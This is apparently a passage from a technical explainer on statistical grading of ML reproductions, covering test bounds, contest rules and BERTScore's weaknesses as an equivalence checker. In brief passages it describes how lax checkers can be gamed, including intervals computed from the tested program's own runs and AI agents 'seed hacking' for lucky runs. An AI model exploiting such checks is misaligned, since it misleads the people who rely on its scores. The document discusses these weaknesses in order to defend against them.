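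The changes seem to have removed most of the false rejections. The best agent scored 100% on version 1.1, and the next four each scored 97.4%, failing one task of 39. Nadgir and colleagues also looked for the causes of 56 failures by ten agents. They attributed 18 to calculating or reporting the wrong quantity, two to precision or rounding, and one to the format of the answer.

None of the four changes narrows the wide intervals. For the questions with varying answers, the simplest improvement would be to run the programs more times. Going from three runs to ten would roughly halve the intervals on average. This would take at most 119 more runs across the original 17 questions. The benchmark includes only programs that finish within 45 minutes, so the additional runs would take under 90 hours of computing in total.

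### Whose runs should set the limit?

Nadgir and colleagues also used a prediction interval in an experiment in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. Under the instructions, a result matched if it equalled the paper's value after rounding to the same number of decimal places. If it didn't, the person or agent was to run the program twice more and check whether "the reproduction value" fell within the 95% prediction interval, using a function that calculates the interval from the reproduced values.

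Taken literally, the second stage can't fail, because none of three numbers can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from their mean, and the interval extends 4.97 standard deviations on either side of it. The researchers probably meant to check whether the paper's value fell within the interval, which is a reasonable test of whether an honest reproduction agrees with the paper.

Even then, the method would be unsafe for a benchmark or a training reward, because the limit would be calculated from the results of the program under test. A program with more variable results would get a wider interval and pass more easily. One that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would match almost any published accuracy. CORE-Bench's checker avoids this by calculating the interval from the developers' own runs, which an agent can't influence.

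## How are limits set for the scores of trained models?

Many tests of machine-learning code train a small model and check that its score passes a fixed bound, such as an accuracy above 0.90. Developers usually choose the bound by intuition, but small changes to it matter a lot.

Suppose a correct program's accuracy is normally distributed with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A bound of 0.90 is two standard deviations below the mean, so the program fails the test in about 2.3% of runs. A suite of 50 such independent tests has at least one failure about 68% of the time, even when every program is correct. The bound also detects faults poorly. If a bug lowers the mean to 0.91, the test fails in only about 16% of runs.

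| Bound | Correct program fails | Suite of 50 has a false alarm | Bug caught, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 16% | almost always | 50% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.89 | 0.13% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.88 | 0.003% | 0.16% | 0.13% |

No bound in the table both keeps false alarms low and catches the bug reliably. Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass on the second try doesn't help much either. With a bound of 0.90, rerunning cuts the suite's false alarm rate to 2.6% but catches the bug only 2.5% of the time.

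Averaging several runs helps because it reduces the noise. The average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.0025. A bound of 0.915 is then two standard deviations from both 0.92 and 0.91, so the test wrongly fails 2.3% of the time and catches the bug 97.7% of the time. However, the test takes 16 times as long.

### Finding tests with unreliable bounds

In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) examined 75 bug reports and code changes in which developers dealt with a flaky test. Randomness in the algorithm was the cause in 45 of them. The most common of the 79 fixes was adjusting the test's threshold (15 cases). Developers fixed the random seed in 12 cases, removed or disabled the test in 10, and marked it for automatic reruns in another 10.

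The researchers then built FLASH, a tool that looks for such tests before they cause trouble. It runs each test 30 times with different seeds and records the value the test checks. To determine whether it has enough runs, it compares the average of the first 10% of values with that of the last 50%. If the gap is large relative to its standard error, FLASH does ten more runs and checks again, up to about 500 runs. It flags the test if any run failed or if the estimated chance of failure is above a limit the user sets.

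FLASH examined 3,166 checks in 17 projects, with an average of 45 runs each. Thirty-two checks failed at least once. The researchers judged 11 to be newly discovered flaky tests, and developers confirmed ten. The other 21 failures came from the researchers' own setup or from tests already known to be flaky.

These numbers probably understate the problem. The test in the example above, which fails 2.3% of the time, has an even chance of passing all its first 30 runs. Most of the checks also returned the same value every time, probably because the projects had fixed their seeds. When the researchers removed the fixed seeds from one project, geomstats, they found a test whose tolerance of 10⁻⁶ was too tight for fp32. The developers agreed to loosen it to 10⁻⁴.

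In a later search with more runs, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) took tests whose values varied between runs, ran each one 500 times, and found 35 flaky tests in 21 of 144 projects. Flakiness may be less common in tests of probabilistic models, which describe data with probability distributions and infer the unknown quantities. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) turned a textbook's advice into checks of 17 properties and tried them on a collection of 59 models. Checks of 14 of the properties could in theory give different verdicts on different runs, but in practice the vast majority of the tests did not. Flakiness depended more on the complexity of the model than on the property being checked.

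### Resetting a bound from extreme results

FLEX, the tool described in the 2021 paper, calculates a new bound for a flaky test. It estimates how often a future run will be worse than a given bound, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods and market losses. If developers simply set the bound at the worst value seen so far, they wouldn't know how often future runs would be worse.

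For a test that requires a value X to stay below a bound, FLEX picks a threshold T and fits a curve to the values above it. The chance that a run exceeds T by more than y is approximately

P(X > T + y) = P(X > T) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ is the scale of the tail and ξ is its shape. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ), and each tenfold reduction in the failure rate moves the bound by 2.3σ. If ξ is clearly positive, the tail is heavy and the bound may be too wide to be useful.

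One test in pyPESTO, a parameter-estimation library, measures the distance between a sampler's output and the correct distribution. It required a distance below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. From 100 runs, FLEX estimated that 99.9% of results would be below 0.2 and 99.99% below 0.3. The researchers proposed raising the limit to 0.2, and the developers accepted it. FLEX fits its curve to at least 50 values, so with 100 runs it treats half of the data as the tail. That could have made the estimate unreliable, but a million further samples matched it.

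When the curve doesn't fit or the tail is heavy, FLEX resamples the observed results to estimate a bound, or marks the test for reruns. If a test fails with probability p and the developer wants it to pass at least once with probability C, the number of attempts is log(1 − C)/log p, rounded up.

FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of the 35 flaky tests. Seventeen were bounds from the fitted curve, two were bounds from resampling and nine were reruns. The other seven tests already had looser bounds than FLEX would have set. The researchers sent 19 of the fixes to developers, who had accepted nine and rejected six by the time the paper came out.

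### Generating bounds for notebooks

Notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, rarely have tests at all. Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, describe NBTestGen, which writes them automatically. It runs a notebook 30 times with different seeds and adds checks of the data, the model's architecture and its scores. For values that vary, it sets the tolerance using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

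P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

For a confidence level c, k is therefore 1/√(1 − c). At 99% confidence, the check accepts any score within ten standard deviations of the mean. In the example at the start of this section, it would accept an accuracy of 0.82.

The researchers tested NBTestGen on 585 notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. NBTestGen generated 21,542 checks, of which 2,442 concerned model performance. To measure how many faults the checks detect, the researchers planted some, such as wrong labels, missing values and deleted network layers.

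| Confidence level | Standard deviations allowed | Lowest accuracy accepted in the example | Checks passed on unchanged notebooks | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.906 | 96.93% | 82% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 0.902 | 98.58% | 78% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.82 | 100.00% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 0.60 | 100.00% | 71% |

Wider limits detect fewer faults, but the loss is smaller than it appears in the table because narrower limits also fail more checks for unrelated reasons. At the 50% level, an estimated 13% of failed checks were not caused by the planted fault, compared with 0.5% at the 99% level.

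Checks of the data and architecture, which vary little or not at all between runs, also accounted for most of the detected faults. Performance checks alone caught 10% of the data faults and 37% of the code faults. A notebook's author can therefore learn more from checking that the training data has the right columns than from adjusting the bound on final accuracy.

Yao and colleagues also applied the checks to 531 older versions of the notebooks. At least one check failed in 370 of them (69.7%), and performance checks failed in 119. The researchers treated these failures as detected regressions, but an older version can differ from the latest one without containing a bug.

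### Does widening a bound hide real faults?

An obvious objection to tools like FLEX is that a developer can make any test pass by widening its bound far enough, even if the test was failing for a good reason. FLEX is open to this objection because it assumes the code under test is correct.

That assumption was wrong for at least three of the 19 tests that the researchers reported to developers. One test came from Hummingbird, a Microsoft library, and compared a model's predictions with those of its PyTorch version. Its absolute tolerance was 0.00001, and FLEX suggested raising it to 3.27. The developers rejected this fix and a second one because such large differences pointed to a real bug, and they later fixed several precision problems in the library. In another project, gensim, the failures came from a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of parallel operations.

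A test in zfit, a library for fitting statistical models, checks whether two samples come from the same distribution and fails if the p-value is below 10⁻⁶. If the samples did come from the same distribution and the statistical test's assumptions held, this should happen about once in a million runs, but FLEX's estimates imply that it happened in about 5% of runs. The developers temporarily lowered the bound to 10⁻⁷ and planned to investigate why the p-values were so low.

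Some developers would rather keep a test that fails too often than widen its tolerance. The developers of PsyNeuLink, a modelling library, rejected a wider tolerance suggested during the FLASH study because they wanted to examine every failure, even one caused only by a change in the random numbers. That works if someone does examine them. A test with a wide tolerance still detects more errors than one that has been removed or disabled, which is what developers did with flaky tests in ten cases in the FLASH study.

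The objection is therefore stronger against widening a limit automatically than against widening it after someone has investigated the failures. A very large proposed increase is a useful warning sign. Doubling a limit from 0.1 to 0.2 is plausible for a noisy sampler, but raising one by a factor of 300,000 is not.

A developer can also measure which faults a wider bound would miss. Xia and colleagues, who found the overly loose bounds described earlier, plant faults in the code and choose the bound that best balances detection against false alarms. Tightening the bounds in 23 tests raised the share of planted faults detected by an average of 15.8 percentage points. Developers had accepted 14 of the 19 changes the researchers sent them and rejected none.

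Even this method is cautious. For normally distributed scores, its formula requires a bound 4.1 standard deviations from the average to guarantee a 99% pass rate, although 2.3 would be enough if the average and standard deviation were known exactly. In the opening example, the bound would be about 0.88 and would almost never catch the bug. Detecting such a small drop takes more runs, regardless of where the bound is set.

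### Rules for public training records

The bounds above favor the program when there is doubt, because noisier results widen the limit. Some public contests instead require competitors to show that their result isn't due to luck.

In one of these contests, competitors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one. An improvement to the model's attention mechanism made it possible to cut 30 training steps. Competitors have a reason to trade any spare quality for speed in this way, so their results tend to end up close to the target, where noise is most likely to affect whether they meet it.

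The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, therefore require enough runs to show that the mean loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of p < 0.01. With a one-sided t-test, this means

mean + t·s/√n ≤ 3.28

where s is the standard deviation of n runs. If s is 0.0015, a competitor with four runs needs a mean of about 3.2766 or lower, while one with ten runs needs only 3.2787. Noise now makes the test harder to pass, and competitors can offset it by doing more runs. Since the rule applies to the mean, single runs can still miss the target. In the ten-run case, about a fifth of them would.

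A statistically significant improvement can still be too small to matter. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest with a ten-minute training limit, a new record must beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) and come with statistical evidence at p < 0.01, according to *record submissions*.

A significance test also offers less protection when competitors try many changes and submit only the best. If 1,000 changes each leave the true mean exactly at the target, about ten will pass at p < 0.01 by luck. This matters in practice now that AI agents enter these contests. The AI company Prime Intellect has run such agents on a NanoGPT track for optimisers. It notes that results there must pass a "statistical noise floor" to prevent seed hacking, or searching for lucky seeds. A simple safeguard is to choose the change using one set of runs and test it on a new set.

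MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark for computer systems, also measures the time needed to reach a quality target. For years, one of its tasks was to train an image classifier to 75.9% accuracy. Submitters repeat each task with different seeds, and the score is the average time, excluding the fastest and slowest runs.

MLPerf also checks convergence, meaning how much training data the model needs to reach the target. A faster computer shouldn't change this amount, so a submission that needs significantly less data than the reference program may have changed the training procedure. The submission passes unless the statistical test finds a difference.

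### Showing that two programs are equivalent

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two programs are equivalent, because the test may have had too few runs to detect one. Suppose a reference program averages 0.92 over three runs and a new version averages 0.91, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so an ordinary t-test finds no significant difference. A grader who took this as proof of equivalence would accept the bug from the opening example, and fewer runs would make this mistake more likely.

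Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two versions differ by too much. The grader chooses a margin δ, the largest acceptable difference, and accepts the new version only if the data rule out a larger difference. The usual method, at the 5% level, is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the average scores and check that it lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

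| Runs of each program | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 0.005? | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.007 to 0.027 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.014 | Yes | No | Yes |

With three runs, the data are too weak to show either that the programs differ or that they are equivalent. With 30 runs, the difference is statistically significant, but the programs are equivalent for anyone who can accept a difference of 0.02. If only a drop in quality matters, the grader can test for that alone, which takes fewer runs.

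The margin has to come from the purpose of the comparison. If a paper claims that one method beats another by one percentage point, a reproduction with a margin of two points can't test the claim, even if scores often vary by two points between seeds. Setting the margin from this variation would also allow a larger loss of quality in a less stable program. A prediction interval like CORE-Bench's instead tests whether a single result could plausibly have come from the original program.

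The number of runs the grader needs depends on the noise and the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and a margin of 0.005, two identical programs need about 70 runs each for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. Halving the margin would require about four times as many runs.

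## How is BERTScore computed, and what does a score of 0.9 mean?

A checker can compare numbers by subtracting them, but it needs another measure for text such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City". One common choice is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed for evaluating machine translations and image captions. It compares words by their vectors, so a synonym can score almost as high as the exact word.

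With the default settings for English, two unrelated sentences have an average BERTScore of about 0.83, so the score can't be read as a percentage of similarity. A score of 0.9 is less than halfway from that average to 1, the score for identical sentences.

### The algorithm

BERTScore takes an output and a reference and works as follows:

1. The software splits both texts into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, and rare ones become several pieces.
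2. A language model gives each token a vector, which depends on the rest of the sentence. "Bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.
3. For every pair of tokens, one from each text, the software calculates the cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
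4. Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text. Several tokens can share the same partner.

Recall (R) is the average of these best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision (P) is the average over the output's tokens. Missing content lowers recall, and added content lowers precision. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "people like foreign cars" and the output is "many consumers prefer imported cars". The similarities in this table are invented but realistic for the default English model.

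| | many | consumers | prefer | imported | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| like | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| foreign | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| cars | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Recall is the average of the largest number in each row: (0.92 + 0.93 + 0.95 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.945. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column: (0.86 + 0.92 + 0.93 + 0.95 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.928. Precision is lower because "many" has no real counterpart, so its best match is "people", which is also the best match for "consumers". F1 is 0.936. Even "cars" scores slightly below 1 against itself, because the words around it differ.

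An optional setting gives rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is −log(m/M), where m is the number of references in the test set that contain it and M is the total number of references. A token found in one reference out of 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, ten times that of a token found in half of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with image captions but not consistently with translations, and the software leaves it off by default. The weighting also needs a large set of references. With only one reference, every token in it has m = M and a weight of zero, so the formula gives no usable score.

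### Why unrelated texts score so high

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores fall in only a small part of that range. Scores from the large version of RoBERTa, the default model for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by the metric's developers.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user compared two unrelated sentences, "who are you" and "look at the dogs", and got a precision of 0.861, a recall of 0.890 and an F1 of 0.875. A checker with a cut-off of 0.85 would accept one as a match for the other.

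Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the vectors may be responsible. If token vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average similarity between two random ones would be near 0. In many language models, they cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which gets closer to 1 as the vectors cluster more tightly.

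*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the crowding to a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate the similarity of any two tokens. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because they share a large first number, and removing that number from both lowers the similarity to 0.

The matching step raises scores further, because each token counts only its best similarity and ignores all the poor ones.

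### Raw and rescaled scores

To spread the scores out, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and calculated their average BERTScore, b. They then rescaled each score with

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

An average unrelated pair now scores 0 and an identical pair still scores 1. Some unrelated pairs score below 0 and others above it.

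The software's release page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, gives results for the same example before and after rescaling. The raw F1 is 0.959333 and the rescaled F1 is 0.759045, which implies that b is about 0.831 for English with RoBERTa-large. A raw score of 0.90 therefore becomes

(0.90 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) ≈ 0.41

On the same scale, a raw 0.85 becomes 0.11, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.70, and the forum user's unrelated pair gets 0.26. A text needs a raw score of 0.983 to reach a rescaled 0.90. In another example from the developers' post, rescaling lowers an average score from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a slightly higher baseline b of 0.838. That baseline would turn a raw 0.90 into 0.38.

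Rescaling BERTScore keeps every pair of texts in the same order, so a raw cut-off of 0.90 and a rescaled cut-off of 0.41 accept the same texts and separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Zhang and colleagues write that rescaling is "intended solely to increase the score readability". It fixes the scores for unrelated text and identical text, but doesn't identify the score between them at which two texts start to mean the same thing.

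### The settings behind a score

b depends on the model and the language, so the same raw score can mean very different things. Zhang and colleagues report raw and rescaled average scores for several translation systems. The table shows one system for each language, with the value of b implied by its two averages.

| Language and model | Raw average | Rescaled average | Implied b | A raw 0.90 becomes |
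|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, RoBERTa-large | 0.943 | 0.664 | 0.831 | 0.41 |
| French, multilingual BERT | 0.890 | 0.706 | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| German, multilingual BERT | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.615 | 0.74 |

The French translations have a lower raw average than the English ones but a higher rescaled average. The unrelated English pair from the forum has a raw score of 0.875, which is higher than the average for German translations. A developer who applies a cut-off of 0.87 from an English project to German would reject many good translations.

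The score also depends on which layer of the language model the vectors come from. The model calculates a new set of vectors at each layer, and BERTScore uses only one set. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best matched human ratings of translations, which was layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for multilingual BERT. The baseline b differs by layer and between precision, recall and F1.

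Several other settings can change a score or its meaning:

- Software version. An update to a library that BERTScore relies on changed how RoBERTa's tokenizer handled spaces, which made the scores agree less well with human ratings until the developers fixed it.
- Spacing. RoBERTa turns repeated spaces into extra tokens, so PyPI recommends removing them first.
- Length. RoBERTa and BERT can read only 510 tokens of text, and the software cuts off the rest. An error after that point has no effect on the score.
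- Number of references. When there are several, Zhang and colleagues keep the highest score, so adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it.
- Baseline. Users have been able to supply their own baseline file since version 0.3.6, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The word "rescaled" therefore doesn't fully identify the scale.

The software prints a code that records many of these settings, such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)", and adds "-rescaled" if the scores are rescaled. The package's PyPI page includes a request that users report this code. A cut-off published without this information can't be reused safely.

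Even with the same settings, typical scores vary between types of text. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) uses rescaled scores throughout. In one dataset, pairs of correct translations of the same sentence averaged 0.587. In another, of corrected essays by learners of English, sentences that still had five errors averaged 0.812 against a corrected version. The essay sentences scored higher because both versions came from the same original and shared most of its wording. A cut-off of 0.7 would reject a typical correct translation and accept a typical essay sentence with five errors.

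### Why one decisive word barely counts

BERTScore is an average over tokens, so the effect of a single wrong word shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose an output is identical to a 20-token reference except for one word, and the best match for that word has a similarity of 0.85. Recall falls by (1 − 0.85)/20 = 0.0075, to 0.9925. If precision falls by the same amount, F1 is also 0.9925.

| Tokens in the sentence | Loss from one changed token | Raw score | Rescaled score |
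|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 0.9925 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

The real loss is usually larger, because changing a word also changes its neighbours' vectors. If the other 19 tokens in the 20-token sentence each fell to a similarity of 0.99, the total loss would be 0.017, more than twice the loss from the changed word alone, but the raw score would still be 0.983. The loss could also be smaller, because the changed word's similarity of 0.85 is only a little above the level of unrelated text. Easily confused words, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", appear in similar contexts and probably have more similar vectors, so swapping them may lower the score less.

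If each changed token has a similarity of 0.85, and we ignore the effect on neighbouring tokens, two thirds of the tokens would have to change before the raw score fell to 0.90.

Giving rare words more weight helps, but not enough. If the changed word has a weight of 6.9 and the other 19 have an average weight of 2, the loss rises from 0.0075 to about 0.023, but the score is still 0.977.

False additions also lower the score only slightly. Suppose an output repeats a 10-token reference and then adds 10 tokens of nonsense, each with a similarity of 0.85 to its closest reference token. Recall stays close to 1, precision is 0.925, and F1 is about 0.96.

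A correct paraphrase changes many words and loses a little of its score on each. The output about imported cars scored 0.936, well below the 0.9925 of a 20-token sentence with one wrong word. If that word reverses the meaning, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the wrong sentence.

The same problem occurs in real translations. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations from German by BERTScore. In the translation ranked 135th, Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night, but in the reference it was Monday. The translation ranked 551st had a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in, which is the same height. Any cut-off low enough to accept the translation with the correct height would also accept the one with the wrong day.

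Hanna and Bojar tested this more systematically, using machine translations that a person had corrected. They took the corrected version as the reference and compared it with the original machine translation, which contained errors, and with an independent translation that was correct. For six of the seven types of error, BERTScore gave the correct translation the higher score in only 44% to 50% of cases, no better than chance. For the seventh, words left untranslated, it did so in 73% of cases. Some categories were small, with as few as 14 examples.

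When the researchers instead used the independent translation as the reference, neither output had the advantage of being its source, and BERTScore scored the corrected version higher than the faulty one in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. BERTScore can therefore detect these errors, but shared wording easily outweighs them. This matters for graders because a wrong answer often repeats most of the reference, for example when both restate the question.

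Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, ask whether a drop from 0.90 to 0.84 means harmless rephrasing or the loss of an essential step. For BERTScore in English, the answer depends first on whether the scores are raw or rescaled. If they are raw, the drop is equivalent to a rescaled drop from 0.41 to 0.05, which is almost the level of unrelated sentences. If they are rescaled, the raw score has fallen by only 0.01, about as much as it would from changing one word in a 15-token sentence.

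Kanda and colleagues tested BERTScore and six other measures on nearly 5,000 workflows, which are lists of steps for carrying out a task. They used rescaled scores and compared the lists step by step. Rewording half of the steps without changing their meaning gave an average BERTScore of 0.79, slightly lower than the 0.81 for deleting about a tenth of the steps.

Deleting more steps didn't always lower the score either. It averaged 0.68 with 30% of the steps missing but 0.72 with 50% missing. The researchers compared the lists step by step from the top and stopped at the end of the shorter one. Deleting more steps therefore left fewer to compare, and the early ones were the least likely to have changed position. A grader that divides long outputs into parts needs a rule for pairing them, and that rule can affect the score as much as the wording does.

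## Do BERTScore cut-offs agree with human judgements of equivalence?

Studies that compare BERTScore with human judgements test whether scores rise with human ratings and whether a cut-off can separate texts that people consider equivalent from those they don't. A grader needs the cut-off to work, but the evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence that scores rise with ratings. In one large test on answers to factual questions, a cut-off accepted about half of the wrong answers.

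Suppose people rate five translations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and BERTScore gives them 0.88, 0.91, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.92. The ratings and scores correlate strongly, at 0.82. But if only the translation rated 5 is equivalent to the reference, any cut-off low enough to accept it also accepts the one rated 4.

### Agreement on which text is better

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BERTScore, tested the first claim on machine translations from a 2018 competition that people had already scored. They compared each system's average BERTScore with its human score. For translation into English, the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for six of the seven source languages. It was 0.499 for Turkish, which had only five systems.

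System-level correlations with human judgements are high partly because averaging reduces noise. If BERTScore's error on a single translation has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging over 3,000 translations reduces that to about 0.0009. A gap of 0.01 between two systems' averages is then informative, but the same gap between two single translations means very little.

BERTScore's developers measured how well it matched human judgements of single translations using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that BERTScore and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.264 for Chinese to 0.550 for German. Ignoring ties, this means BERTScore agreed with people on which of two translations was better between 63% and 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences, agreed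 between 57% and 71% of the time. BERTScore was a real improvement in 2019, but a checker that used it to judge each text separately would still make many mistakes.

A metric can correlate almost perfectly with human scores and still be unreliable when systems are close in quality. In another experiment, the developers mixed the outputs of real systems to create 10,000 artificial systems, then used BERTScore to pick the best of 100 chosen at random. For Czech to English, BERTScore's correlation with human scores was 0.978, but it identified the best system in only 17.5% of trials.

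The choice between BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 can matter as much as the choice of metric. Across 12 image-captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people considered at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.322 for F1 and slightly negative for precision.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) examines how much two translation systems must differ on each of several metrics before people notice a difference. This helps decide whether a new system is better than an old one. But the metric differences are between averages over whole test sets, so they can't be turned into a cut-off for a single text.

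### Paraphrases and word-order traps

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the second claim, using BERTScore to score 5,000 pairs of Quora questions labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Its AUC, the chance that a random duplicate pair scores higher than a random non-duplicate pair, was 0.761. Guessing would give 0.5.

BERTScore's developers then tested it on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs created by swapping words, so that the two sentences look alike but may differ in meaning. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". On 667 such pairs, BERTScore's AUC fell to 0.685. The developers call this a slight drop, which is fair in comparison with BLEU, whose AUC fell from 0.707 to 0.527. Classifiers trained on ordinary Quora pairs did even worse. The best one's AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.351, which means it tended to score non-paraphrases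 above real paraphrases.

An AUC doesn't depend on any cut-off, but it limits what a cut-off can achieve. If the scores of the traps and the real paraphrases were normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would pass about 31% of the traps and reject about 31% of the real paraphrases at an AUC of 0.761. At 0.685, both error rates would be about 37%.

### Answers to factual questions

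Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested a cut-off directly in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They collected answers from five question-answering systems to 3,020 questions that people had typed into Google, and judged by hand whether each answer was correct, creating a dataset called EVOUNA. They then put the question in front of both the answer and the reference, calculated BERTScore, and accepted scores of 0.5 or more. This cut-off rejected more than a quarter of the answers. Almost all raw scores from the default English model would be above 0.5, so the scores were probably rescaled or came from another model.

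| Checker | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.5 | 57.7% | 14.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Search for the reference answer in the output | 57.5% | 14.7% | 1.1% | 26.8% |
| GPT-3.5 as LLM judge | 57.8% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 24.5% |

BERTScore accepted 52% of the wrong answers and rejected 20% of the correct ones. Overall, it agreed with the human verdicts 71.3% of the time. Accepting every answer would have produced 71.7% agreement, because that share of the answers was correct. The simple text search rejected about as many correct answers as BERTScore but accepted only 4% of the wrong ones. A second person agreed with the original human verdicts in about 96% of cases, so unclear questions explain little of BERTScore's disagreement with them.

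The errors also depended on which system wrote the answer. The last two columns in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

| System | Average length (tokens) | Correct according to people | Accepted by BERTScore | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 4.8 | 68.9% | 82.5% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 52% | 19% |
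| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0% | 71.9% | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8% | 74.5% | 46% | 18% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9% | 64.8% | 43% | 30% |

The BERTScore cut-off ranked FiD, an older system that gives answers of a few words, first and Bing Chat last, while human judgement ranked Bing Chat first and FiD fourth. BERTScore favours FiD because two short texts that begin with the same question share most of their words whatever the answer is. Bing Chat scores lower because correct explanations that go beyond the reference reduce precision.

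The same cut-off rejected 36% of FiD's correct answers on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, compared with 8% of its correct answers on the Google questions.

Wang and colleagues chose the 0.5 cut-off as "the most natural choice" rather than by testing alternatives. In samples of BERTScore's errors, they attributed 15% to 33%, depending on the system, to answers that scored just on the wrong side of the cut-off. A better cut-off could have corrected some of these, but most of the errors had other causes, such as paraphrases, missed context and additional detail.

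Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, tuned the BERTScore cut-off to human judgements. They asked people to compare answers to questions about Wikipedia passages with reference answers, leaving out exact matches. An answer counted as equivalent if it conveyed at least the same relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading. Two people who rated the same pair agreed 92% of the time. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on 9,090 examples and tested it on 5,831 others.

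| Checker | Cut-off | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything except exact matches | none | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 0.5 | 70.3% |
| BERTScore | tuned | 70.9% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Word overlap (F1) | tuned | 82.9% |
| Classifier trained on human verdicts | tuned | 89.8% |

Tuning the cut-off improved BERTScore by only 0.6 percentage points, and plain word overlap still scored 12 points higher. The tuned cut-off was probably too lenient for the test set, because about 70% of the tuning pairs were equivalent, compared with about 45% of the test pairs. But the same mismatch affected word overlap. Rank correlation with human verdicts, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also lower for BERTScore (0.52) than for word overlap (0.69).

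Two of the researchers' examples show why short answers are difficult. When the question asks which types of teachers are retiring and the reference is "secondary school teachers", people accept "secondary school". When the question is about the weather in Southern California and the reference is "infrequent rain", people reject "rain". Each answer omits one word of its reference, but whether the omission matters depends on the question, which isn't used in a score calculated only from the answer and its reference.

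### Sentences rated for similarity

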